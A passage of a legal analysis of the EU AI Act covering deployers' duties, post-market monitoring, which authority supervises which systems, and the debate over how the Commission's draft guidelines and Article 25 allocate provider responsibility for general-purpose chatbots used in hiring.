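Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It may also relax individual AI Act requirements for other products, such as medical devices, where the product law already gives equal or better protection, so an auditor of such a product has to read both laws.

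### What the deployer has to check

A provider's assessment cannot cover how a particular employer uses the tool, so Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. The employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its staff, it must inform them and their representatives.

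An auditor at the employer's office would therefore ask who reviews the rankings, what training they had and whether they have time to open the rejected files. A provider's certificate or declaration does not include this information.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. This duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

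A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool does not have to, even though the effect on applicants is the same. A bank must do one for its credit tool. A public hospital does not have to do one for the diagnostic aid, because Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as regulated products. Data protection law may still require the supermarket chain and the hospital to do a separate impact assessment.

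In the assessment, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need the authority's approval. The AI Office must supply a questionnaire for the assessment. Under the amended article, deployers may reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, but an auditor should check that those parts cover discrimination and access to services as well as privacy.

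A person affected by a decision can also trigger a check. If the decision was based on the output of an Annex III system, Article 86 lets her ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is again excluded, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A rejected applicant would learn what part the ranking played, but Article 86 does not entitle her to the model's code or the other applicants' scores.

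Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant rejected this month would probably have to rely on data protection law instead.

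### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, it now has to issue only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

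The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights also count, so a ranking tool that unlawfully marks down women can cause a serious incident. The provider generally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure disruption.

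These deadlines work well for incidents that somebody notices, such as a crash or an overdose. Discrimination in hiring may show only when someone compares how often the tool shortlists men and women across hundreds of vacancies. An auditor should check that the monitoring plan includes this comparison, because without it the provider may not learn that there is an incident to report.

For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The device laws have their own procedure for reporting injuries.

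A new version of the underlying model requires a new conformity assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to replace its licensed model every few months can describe those updates in advance and test each against fixed criteria. If it planned nothing and the new model ranks applicants differently, an auditor can no longer rely much on its old declaration.

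Authorities can examine a high-risk system at any time after release. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and the data sets used in development, where appropriate through a technical interface. To obtain the source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

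### What remains for the lower tiers

The CV formatter falls outside the high-risk tier under an exception, but its provider must still document why and register the product. The European Parliament and Council kept this registration duty and shortened the entry. The provider will still have to name the exception it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons. A journalist or researcher who looks up the formatter will see which exception the provider claims but not why, although an authority can demand the full assessment.

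The customer-service chatbot needs no conformity assessment, certificate or registration. Its provider decides how to meet Article 50, and an authority may check the result later. An auditor could check much of this from outside by opening a chat to see whether the notice appears and testing whether software can detect the marking in the chatbot's text. Codes of practice can help providers with marking and labelling. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may adopt common rules instead.

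The email tool triggers even fewer checks. Its provider has nothing to demonstrate under the Act apart from marking the tool's text and supporting staff's AI literacy. Authorities can still investigate the tool, because Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance law to every AI system within the Act's scope. They can also challenge a provider that has wrongly classified an Annex III system as not high-risk.

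### The supervisor changes with the use

Before the 2026 amendment, the AI Office already had powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amended Article 75(1) makes it exclusively competent for them, and counts companies in the same corporate group as one provider. The law excludes four kinds of system from this rule:

- systems related to products under Annex I
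- systems used in critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, within the limits of Article 74(6)
- systems used in the administration of justice

National authorities supervise the excluded systems and most systems that another company builds on the same model. The AI Office remains responsible for the model itself, including the extra evaluation duties for models with systemic risk.

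Suppose the model's developer sells a recruitment tool, and a start-up sells a competing one built on the same model. The two tools could produce nearly identical scores, but different authorities supervise their providers. A provider and a deployer may also have different supervisors, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. For credit tools, the financial supervisor also oversees regulated banks' use of high-risk AI in their financial services.

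| Tool | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool from the model's developer | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Recruitment tool from a start-up that licenses the model | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |
| Credit tool that the model's developer sells to a bank | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
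| The same credit tool, if the bank builds it on the licensed model | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |

The financial exception covers only systems "provided by" financial institutions, so a technology company does not leave the AI Office's supervision just because its customer is a bank.

A start-up's voting-advice chatbot would come under the data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. If the model's developer offered the chatbot, the AI Office would supervise it instead, because the exception for justice does not cover elections. The medical device authority supervises the diagnostic aid, whoever built it, unless the member state has designated another authority. The AI Office is also responsible for systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, even if the platform uses someone else's model.

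This division makes some investigations harder. If an employer's use of the developer's recruitment tool appears to discriminate, the national authority can investigate the employer but must ask the AI Office to investigate the developer. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. For the start-up's tool, the national authority can investigate both the start-up and the employer. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

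The AI Office is also responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. It must assign them to notified bodies, which the provider pays. Because products are among the exceptions, these assessments will mainly cover biometric systems from model developers.

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. The European Parliament and Council left this paragraph unchanged when they rewrote the one before it and added another after it. It fits awkwardly with the exclusive competence the AI Office now has over a chatbot such as ChatGPT, whose provider also develops the model. Joint evaluation seems most useful for a general assistant that one company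 builds on another's model. Article 75(2) does not make either kind of chatbot high-risk, so the authority must first establish which requirements apply.

### The missing standards

A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. The only such standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published its decision on the standard.

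*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that the standard supports Article 17. The standard therefore helps an auditor judge whether a company has orderly procedures for building AI. It does not set how representative a set of CVs must be or how many good applicants a ranking tool may wrongly reject, so a company could run an excellent quality system and still sell an inaccurate tool.

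In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The others were still unfinished in October 2026, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. It instead refers their providers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of conformity.

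The remaining standards will matter most where providers assess themselves, because they will determine how demanding those assessments are. The experts writing the standards are therefore deciding much of what the law will mean in practice. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

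Her request follows an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the drafting of the standards by a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. When opening the inquiry, the European Ombudsman noted that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants, and that the Commission had cited data protection and copyright as reasons. The Commission replied in detail in February 2026. In a later letter, the Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and tries to make the process inclusive, but found that important transparency issues remained. Without the minutes or the list, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that will have to meet a threshold also helped to set it.

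## The view that the provider's own description should decide

A CV-ranking tool has an obvious purpose. A general chatbot can also rank CVs, but it can summarise reports or plan a holiday too, so someone has to decide which of these uses count towards its risk category. That decision could depend on the provider's description, the choice of the business that uses the chatbot, the effect on people, or the capability of the underlying model. The European Commission relies on the provider's description in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, but it does not let providers benefit from a vague one.

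### What paragraphs 10 to 13 require

The draft has three parts, which cover general principles, regulated products and the uses in Annex III. The law firm Wilson Sonsini counts over 130 pages of examples. The rules on intended purpose take up about one page, in paragraphs 10 to 13.

In paragraph 10, the European Commission repeats the Article 3(12) definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which falls outside that purpose. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe the system's functions and intended use unambiguously. A provider that has many contexts in mind should describe them so that others can tell whether any is high-risk.

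Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. The Commission deems a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, making the system high-risk, if the provider's materials present it as suitable for a wide range of settings and tasks, without consistently restricting what it is for or ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

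A provider can avoid this result by excluding high-risk uses. But a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation of the product promote those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Paragraph 12 adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the documents that Article 3(12) names. A provider may therefore rely on an exclusion in its usage policy, but it must expect an authority to compare that policy with its advertising.

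Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. A provider in doubt may ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. In the desk's checklist, on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the question about the purpose specified by the provider also comes before the questions about Annex I and Annex III.

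The European Commission applies the same principle in its examples. In one, border authorities use a ship with a camera system that detects people in the water. The system falls outside the high-risk uses in border control if the provider intends it only to prevent collisions and has technically limited it to that task. A system with the same ability falls within those uses if the provider intends it to alert border guards. Similarly, a tool for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. The Commission makes an exception if the tool in practice selects or excludes the person instead of the proposal.

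DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed tools, such as general chatbots, have high-risk purposes unless their providers clearly exclude them. The firm thinks clear exclusion may be difficult, since many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) points out that the paragraph changes what some had assumed about general-purpose assistants. The title is slightly too broad, because the Commission emphasises feasible uses, and a text-only chatbot cannot recognise faces in a crowd.

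The presumption probably does not extend to medical devices either. A chatbot that can answer questions about symptoms is a medical device only if it meets the definition in the Medical Device Regulation, which guidelines on the AI Act cannot change.

Even so, the presumption could be very demanding. Customers could rank applicants, score borrowers and read callers' emotions with a chatbot that accepts text, voice and video. If its intended purpose covers all three uses, its provider would need suitable test data and error rates for each. While the relevant standards are missing, it would also need a notified body to assess the emotion recognition. Few providers could do this for every feasible use in Annex III, so most would have a strong reason to write exclusions instead.

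### Why the provider's words should count

Without a rule like paragraph 12, a company could advertise a chatbot to HR departments, earn money from every shortlist the chatbot produced, and avoid the high-risk rules with one line in its terms that applicants would never see. Under the Commission's reading, the company must either accept the duties of selling a hiring tool or stop selling the chatbot for hiring.

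The provider also knows the system best. It chooses the model, writes the model's instructions, and decides which requests the product refuses. It can test the system on thousands of CVs before the first sale. A small employer that buys a subscription can do very little of this, even if it is the one that decides to rank applicants.

Another reason to rely on the provider's description is that there is no record of actual use when a provider classifies its system before the first sale. The European Commission also wants a classification to have the same effect in every member state. If actual use decided the risk category, the same chatbot could be high-risk in one office and not in the next, and its provider might not know about either use.

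Finally, the Commission describes the Act as a product-safety law, and product-safety law already treats marketing as evidence of purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device's intended purpose depends partly on the manufacturer's label, instructions and promotional materials. A company that advertises an app for diagnosing skin cancer can hardly avoid the device rules by calling it a wellness product in the small print. The analogy is weaker for a chatbot because its provider, unlike the maker of a thermometer, cannot list everything the product is for.

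A more serious weakness is that a provider can easily change its description. Slaughter and May, another law firm, suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. Both suggestions are sensible, but a provider could follow them without improving the product or testing anything. If its customers kept using the product to rank applicants, those applicants would be no safer, even with the paperwork in order. The value of this approach thus depends partly on how closely people's use of a model matches its stated purposes.

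### One chatbot under three descriptions

Suppose a company sells businesses a chatbot that reads documents and answers questions about them. The model can rank CVs if a customer uploads them, and the company could easily foresee that some customers will. The versions below differ only in the description, except that the third also includes a refusal.

In the first version, the website offers an assistant for any task at work. Neither the instructions nor the terms mention recruitment, credit or any other high-risk use. Under paragraph 12 the chatbot is high-risk, because its presentation is broad, the company has set no limits, and ranking CVs is feasible and foreseeable. The company may never have thought it was selling a recruitment tool. The omission would matter much less if the company had described the chatbot as a tool for answering questions about product manuals, because that presentation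 is narrow.

In the second version, the terms forbid customers to use the chatbot for recruitment or credit decisions, but the website describes a retailer that used it to find its five best applicants in an afternoon. This chatbot is also high-risk, and the reasoning is simpler because the promotional material specifies hiring, so the definition in Article 3(12) covers that use without any presumption. The exclusion of credit decisions is harder to judge. It may hold, since the company does not promote that use, but an authority might take the retailer's story as a sign that the company does not mean its terms.

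In the third version, the company excludes every high-risk use in its terms, instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The chatbot also refuses to rank uploaded CVs. This chatbot is not high-risk, and only the transparency duties of Article 50 remain. An employer might get around the refusal by asking for a table that lists each candidate's strengths and scores them out of ten. That would be misuse outside the intended purpose, and the employer could take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

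Paragraph 12 does not expressly require the refusal. It concerns the provider's materials, so a chatbot with thorough written exclusions and no technical block would probably also stay out of the high-risk category. Elsewhere, the Commission gives weight to how a product behaves, as with the chatbot that declines to give voting advice and the camera system limited to preventing collisions. A block also makes the written exclusion more credible. An auditor who watches the chatbot rank ten CVs on request has good reason to doubt technical documentation that excludes this use. The Commission should state in the final text whether written limits are enough.

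### Whether the definition stretches that far

Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends, as specified in its materials, and a provider that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The Commission deems the purpose to include hiring anyway, and so seems to replace the provider's intention with its own. Its reference to foreseeable uses also raises a problem, because Article 3(13) uses foreseeability to define misuse. Paragraph 10 places such misuse outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later the Commission treats foreseeability as a reason to include a use.

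Other parts of the Act support this objection. The Parliament and the Council made foreseeable output count in the ban on intimate imagery but wrote nothing similar into Article 6. Article 25 covers general-purpose systems that start outside the high-risk category and enter it when someone else changes their purpose. The negotiators also dropped the Council's plan to extend high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.

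The Commission's defenders can reply that Article 3(12) concerns what a provider has written, not what it privately had in mind. A company that advertises a chatbot for any task at work has specified a use that includes ranking applicants. On this reading, the Commission is only interpreting broad words, and "deemed" means that the company cannot later claim to have meant less than it wrote. Foreseeability helps show what those words cover. Misuse remains a separate concept, because a use can be misuse only if it falls outside limits the provider has set. This fits Wilson Sonsini's reading of the draft, in which foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose.

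The reply is persuasive for a chatbot sold for any task, but less so for one that its provider calls only a helpful assistant, because that description specifies very little and the Commission has to supply the rest. The Commission should also clarify the phrase "in particular", and say so if feasibility is a condition of the presumption. If feasibility is only an example of when the presumption applies, a provider could have to answer for uses its chatbot cannot perform.

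### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of steps, often with the help of other software or other agents. If a manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy, it might search for candidates, read their profiles, rank them and send invitations. Paragraph 12 covers how to classify the agent's risk if one company sold it for any task and set no limits. The classification is less clear if agents from several companies share the work, because each company describes its own agent and perhaps nobody has described the combination.

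Under paragraph 75, the European Commission classifies linked agents as one system. The paragraph requires an intended high-risk purpose but does not specify whose intention counts if a customer or another agent combined the agents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

Paragraphs 76 and 90 are also inconsistent. Under paragraph 76, an agent that only schedules job interviews could stay exempt as a separable function with no material influence on the assessment. Under paragraph 90, however, a system cannot be exempt if it forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this applies even if the scheduling has no influence on who gets the job. Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, on natural persons, although the intended reference is presumably paragraph 75. The Commission probably intends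 the limits in paragraphs 75 and 76 to apply here too, but as drafted, the scheduling agent could become high-risk because of the other agents it is connected to.

Exclusions are also harder to enforce in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot can refuse to rank applicants, but an agent might write a short program that sorts a spreadsheet of names by years of experience, and no single step would look like recruitment. Official advice on agents is at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future work.

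### The standing of the draft

The guidelines will remain non-binding after adoption, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, concludes that a provider whose classification contradicts the guidelines needs to document why.

The European Commission extended the consultation's closing date from 23 June to 23 July 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives the later date and presents the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Slaughter and May, writing before the extension, found no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

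No final version had appeared by early December, and Uuk's 24 November overview of the Commission's recent steps does not mention one. Paragraph 12 therefore still reads as it did in May.

The Commission can still revise the paragraph before adoption. If it keeps the wording and the Court of Justice later rejects it, the Commission could not restore the rule on its own. It can amend the list in Annex III and the exceptions in Article 6(3), but only the Parliament and the Council can change the definition of intended purpose.

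## The view that whoever chooses the high-risk use should answer for it

A general chatbot ranks job applicants only when somebody asks it to, so much of the software industry concludes that the employer who asks should answer for the ranking. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, makes this case in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its 15 July reply to the Commission's draft guidelines. BSA argues that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use changes the system's intended purpose and therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c).

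BSA objects mainly to paragraph 12, under which a chatbot marketed for any task is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. BSA says that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. It adds that when a provider classifies its system, no customer has yet chosen a high-risk use.

"Eliminate" is too strong, because a chatbot with clear exclusions would still be a general-purpose system outside the high-risk category. BSA would accept much less than an exclusion, as long as the provider clearly presented the system as general-purpose and not specifically designed for particular high-risk uses. A company could truthfully say that about almost any chatbot and still let every customer use it to rank applicants.

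ACT, the Association for Competitive Technology, represents small software developers. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), filed on 23 June, builds on paragraph 12 instead of opposing it. ACT wants the Commission to confirm that a narrow product with a clearly limited purpose does not become high-risk because of what the model inside it could do. It also asks that "ordinary configuration, fine-tuning, or contextual deployment" not unexpectedly turn a customer into a provider.

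The two requests conflict. BSA wants every high-risk use to shift responsibility to the customer, while ACT wants ordinary use not to shift responsibility at all. If the Commission granted both, an employer might use a general chatbot to rank applicants without anyone being the provider of a high-risk system.

### How another party becomes the provider

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

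- Under Article 25(1)(a), it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A staffing agency that sells a licensed CV-ranking tool under its own brand would be an example. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- Under Article 25(1)(b), it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
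- Under Article 25(1)(c), it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Under Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a regulated product counts as the provider of a high-risk AI safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name, even if another company built the AI.

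*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys a tool its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

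It is less clear whether the retailer becomes a provider if it only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. Schnurr points out that much depends on which changes the vendor foresaw in its original conformity assessment. A vendor that tests a wide range of settings in advance lets its customers adjust the tool without becoming providers. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves more of the work to its customers.

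Article 25(1)(a) has an awkward result under the Commission's reading of general chatbots, which supports BSA's position. Suppose a company licenses a chatbot that is high-risk only because its provider set no limits on its use, and gives it an in-house name. The company has put its own name on a high-risk system, so it could become the provider even if nobody there uses the chatbot for hiring.

### Why the customer should answer

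The best argument for the industry's view is that only the customer knows the setting, the data and the people affected. Suppose two employers use the same chatbot to rank job applicants. One is hiring an accountant and reads all 30 applications. The other has 20,000 applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects everyone ranked outside the top tenth without opening their files. The second use is far riskier for applicants, but the chatbot's provider can't see the cut-off or whether anyone reads the files.

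The provider would also struggle to find the representative data that Article 10 requires. A chatbot company would need CVs from every occupation, country and language in which a customer might recruit, whereas the warehouse employer already has 20,000 CVs.

The provider also cannot easily find out what its customers are doing. Schnurr thinks a company that sells access to many customers through a programming interface may be unable to monitor all their uses, and that even a company with few customers may see little of what they do. Closer monitoring would create a privacy problem, because the company would have to read prompts that contain applicants' personal data.

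These arguments show that the employer must have duties, which it already has as a deployer under Article 26. But they don't justify also making it document the system's design or test its resistance to manipulation, because the company that built the system knows far more about both.

ACT would give responsibility to whoever has "genuine control over the relevant risk". That control is divided between the employer and the chatbot company, so the principle favours the company less than it seems to. The employer decides whom to rank and what to do with the result, while the chatbot company decides when to replace the model and which requests to refuse. An academic article, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, starts from four principles for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the hiring example, the employer controls the use, but the chatbot company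 can foresee it, earns money from it and is better able to test the system.

### When pasting CVs into a chatbot changes its purpose

Suppose the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring as a use, but a recruiter pastes in 40 CVs and asks for the best five. It is not obvious that her employer has "modified the intended purpose".

Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to the provider's materials, and the recruiter has changed none of them. DLA Piper treats the user of a multi-purpose system as the one who defines its intended purpose, but the definition mentions only the provider. However, under a strictly literal reading, Article 25(1)(c) would apply to almost no cases, since customers cannot rewrite a provider's manual. The provision makes sense only if a customer can give the system a new purpose.

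It is unclear how much it takes to modify an AI system's intended purpose. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as a separate concept, which suggests that not every use outside the intended purpose modifies it. If one prompt were enough, a recruiter who broke company rules once could oblige her employer to set up a quality management system and sign a declaration of conformity.

Schnurr describes a clear case in which a company connects a general chatbot to its own recruiting tool, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider because it has given the chatbot a new purpose, even though the chatbot has not changed.

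Schnurr is less certain about a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. The HR employees rank candidates by hand, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. The same uncertainty arises when lecturers grade exams by hand against the assistant's sample answers. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

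Whether the organisation itself chose the use is a sensible test of its responsibility. If the HR department saves a ranking prompt and tells recruiters to use it for every vacancy, the employer has given the chatbot a hiring purpose, even though nobody wrote any code. One recruiter's unauthorised experiment looks more like misuse. But if half the recruiters rank applicants this way and their managers know it, the employer should still be responsible, even if it never wrote the practice down. An auditor could look for saved prompts, internal instructions and shortlists that match the chatbot's answers.

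This test does not work when an agent starts ranking candidates without being told to during a broader task, because no one at the company has decided on that use. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

### Who is the provider under each view

The Commission and BSA disagree most about a chatbot sold without limits on its use. Under the Commission's draft, the chatbot is already high-risk and its purpose already includes hiring, so Article 25(1)(c) cannot apply. The chatbot company is the provider and must assess conformity before the sale, while an employer that uses the chatbot to rank job applicants remains a deployer. In BSA's view, the employer is both provider and deployer and must assess conformity before ranking applicants.

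Once a provider has clearly excluded hiring, the two views largely agree. The table compares them for four situations.

| Situation | BSA's view | The Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot sold for any task, without limits | Employer is provider and deployer; employer assesses conformity | Chatbot company is provider and assesses conformity; employer is deployer |
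| An employer organises ranking with a chatbot whose provider clearly excludes hiring | Employer is provider and deployer; employer assesses conformity | Same result, under Article 25(1)(c) |
| One recruiter tries this without permission | Employer, since any high-risk use counts | Unsettled |
| A start-up sells its own ranking tool, built on a general-purpose model, to an employer | Start-up is provider and assesses conformity; employer is deployer | Same result |

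For hiring tools, the assessment is internal in every row. If a thousand employers ranked applicants with the same unlimited chatbot, BSA's view would require a thousand self-assessments, each by a company that knows its own applicants but not the system. The Commission's view would require only one, by a company that knows the system but not the applicants.

If the chatbot company also developed the underlying model, the choice decides whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the provider.

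### What the original provider must hand over

A new provider needs information from the old one. When Article 25(1) makes another party the provider, Article 25(2) releases the original company from that role for the specific system but obliges it to cooperate closely with its successor. Until 2026, the article described this help only in general terms, as necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The European Parliament and Council kept those words and specified that the help must include, where relevant:

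- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties under Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Information and targeted access from the chatbot company could make a great difference to an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants. The company might know, for example, that its product favours whichever CVs come first in a long prompt. Targeted access, which the Act does not define, might mean a fixed version of the model, so that an update does not invalidate the results halfway through a test.

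The duty has a large exception. It does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system must not become a high-risk one. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, likewise reads the exception as lifting the duty to cooperate. (Taken literally, the exception switches off all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that ends the original company's role as provider. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted to keep a company responsible for a use because it forbade that use, and the exception's closing words mention only cooperation and documentation.)

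Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot company can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses. Under Article 25(2), the same exclusion also frees the company from having to help anyone who uses the chatbot for a high-risk purpose anyway. An employer that ignores the exclusion takes on all the duties of a provider, but has no right under that paragraph to the documents and access it would need to fulfil them.

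This result has a fair defence. A company that refuses to sell its chatbot for hiring should not have to document how well the chatbot performs at hiring, and an employer that wants a ranking tool can buy one from a company that offers it. This is a good reply to an employer who objects, but not to the applicants, who did not choose the chatbot and may never learn that the employer used it.

The Commission's position may make the problem worse, because paragraph 12 encourages providers to write exclusions and each valid exclusion removes the duty to help. Under BSA's approach, a chatbot without an exclusion would not be high-risk, but its provider would owe full cooperation to any customer that became a provider. Many companies would probably write the exclusion anyway, since they would lose little by it unless they wanted to sell for high-risk uses.

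### Whether supplier agreements fill the gap

The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers are another way to obtain information. The 2026 amendment expressly added suppliers of AI models. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

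Article 25(4), unlike Article 25(2), has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr, writing shortly before the amendment became law, found it unclear whether a company that had excluded such uses could still owe help under Article 25(4). The final text gives some support to the view that it could, because the Parliament and the Council rewrote both provisions and put the exception in only one.

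Schnurr (2026) argues for a narrower duty in a companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such a use or have knowingly accepted it. Otherwise, he warns, duties designed for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services. For example, a search engine's operator may not know that a hiring agent consults it while ranking candidates.

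Even if the strict reading is right, an employer that has broken the chatbot's terms is in a weak position to negotiate, because the supplier could close its account. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but these would be voluntary.

A willing supplier may not have the information either. A chatbot company that licenses its model from another developer may know little about the training data, and the employer has no contract with that developer. Schnurr proposes that each company ask its own supplier, so that information passes along the chain of existing contracts. He concedes that Article 25(4) largely does not cover the earlier contracts in that chain. It refers only to agreements with the provider of the high-risk system.

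Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts about a product, sharing test results under a confidentiality agreement, and letting a trusted third party check the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses. An auditor could be that third party and tell the employer whether the evidence is adequate without disclosing it.

### What model developers must tell everyone who builds on them

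Article 53(1)(b) applies regardless of these agreements. The developer of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems. The documentation must enable these companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data.

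This duty applies even to developers that forbid high-risk uses. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, but anyone can download an open-source model and test it directly.

This documentation is a useful start for the start-up that builds a ranking tool, but it helps the employer with a chatbot subscription less. The employer has only typed text into a finished product, so it may not count as a company that integrates a model. The documentation also describes the model and not the chatbot around it, whose hidden instructions and filters can change a ranking. Article 53(1)(b) covers only information, so it gives nobody a right to test anything.

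### Can a small business test what it cannot inspect?

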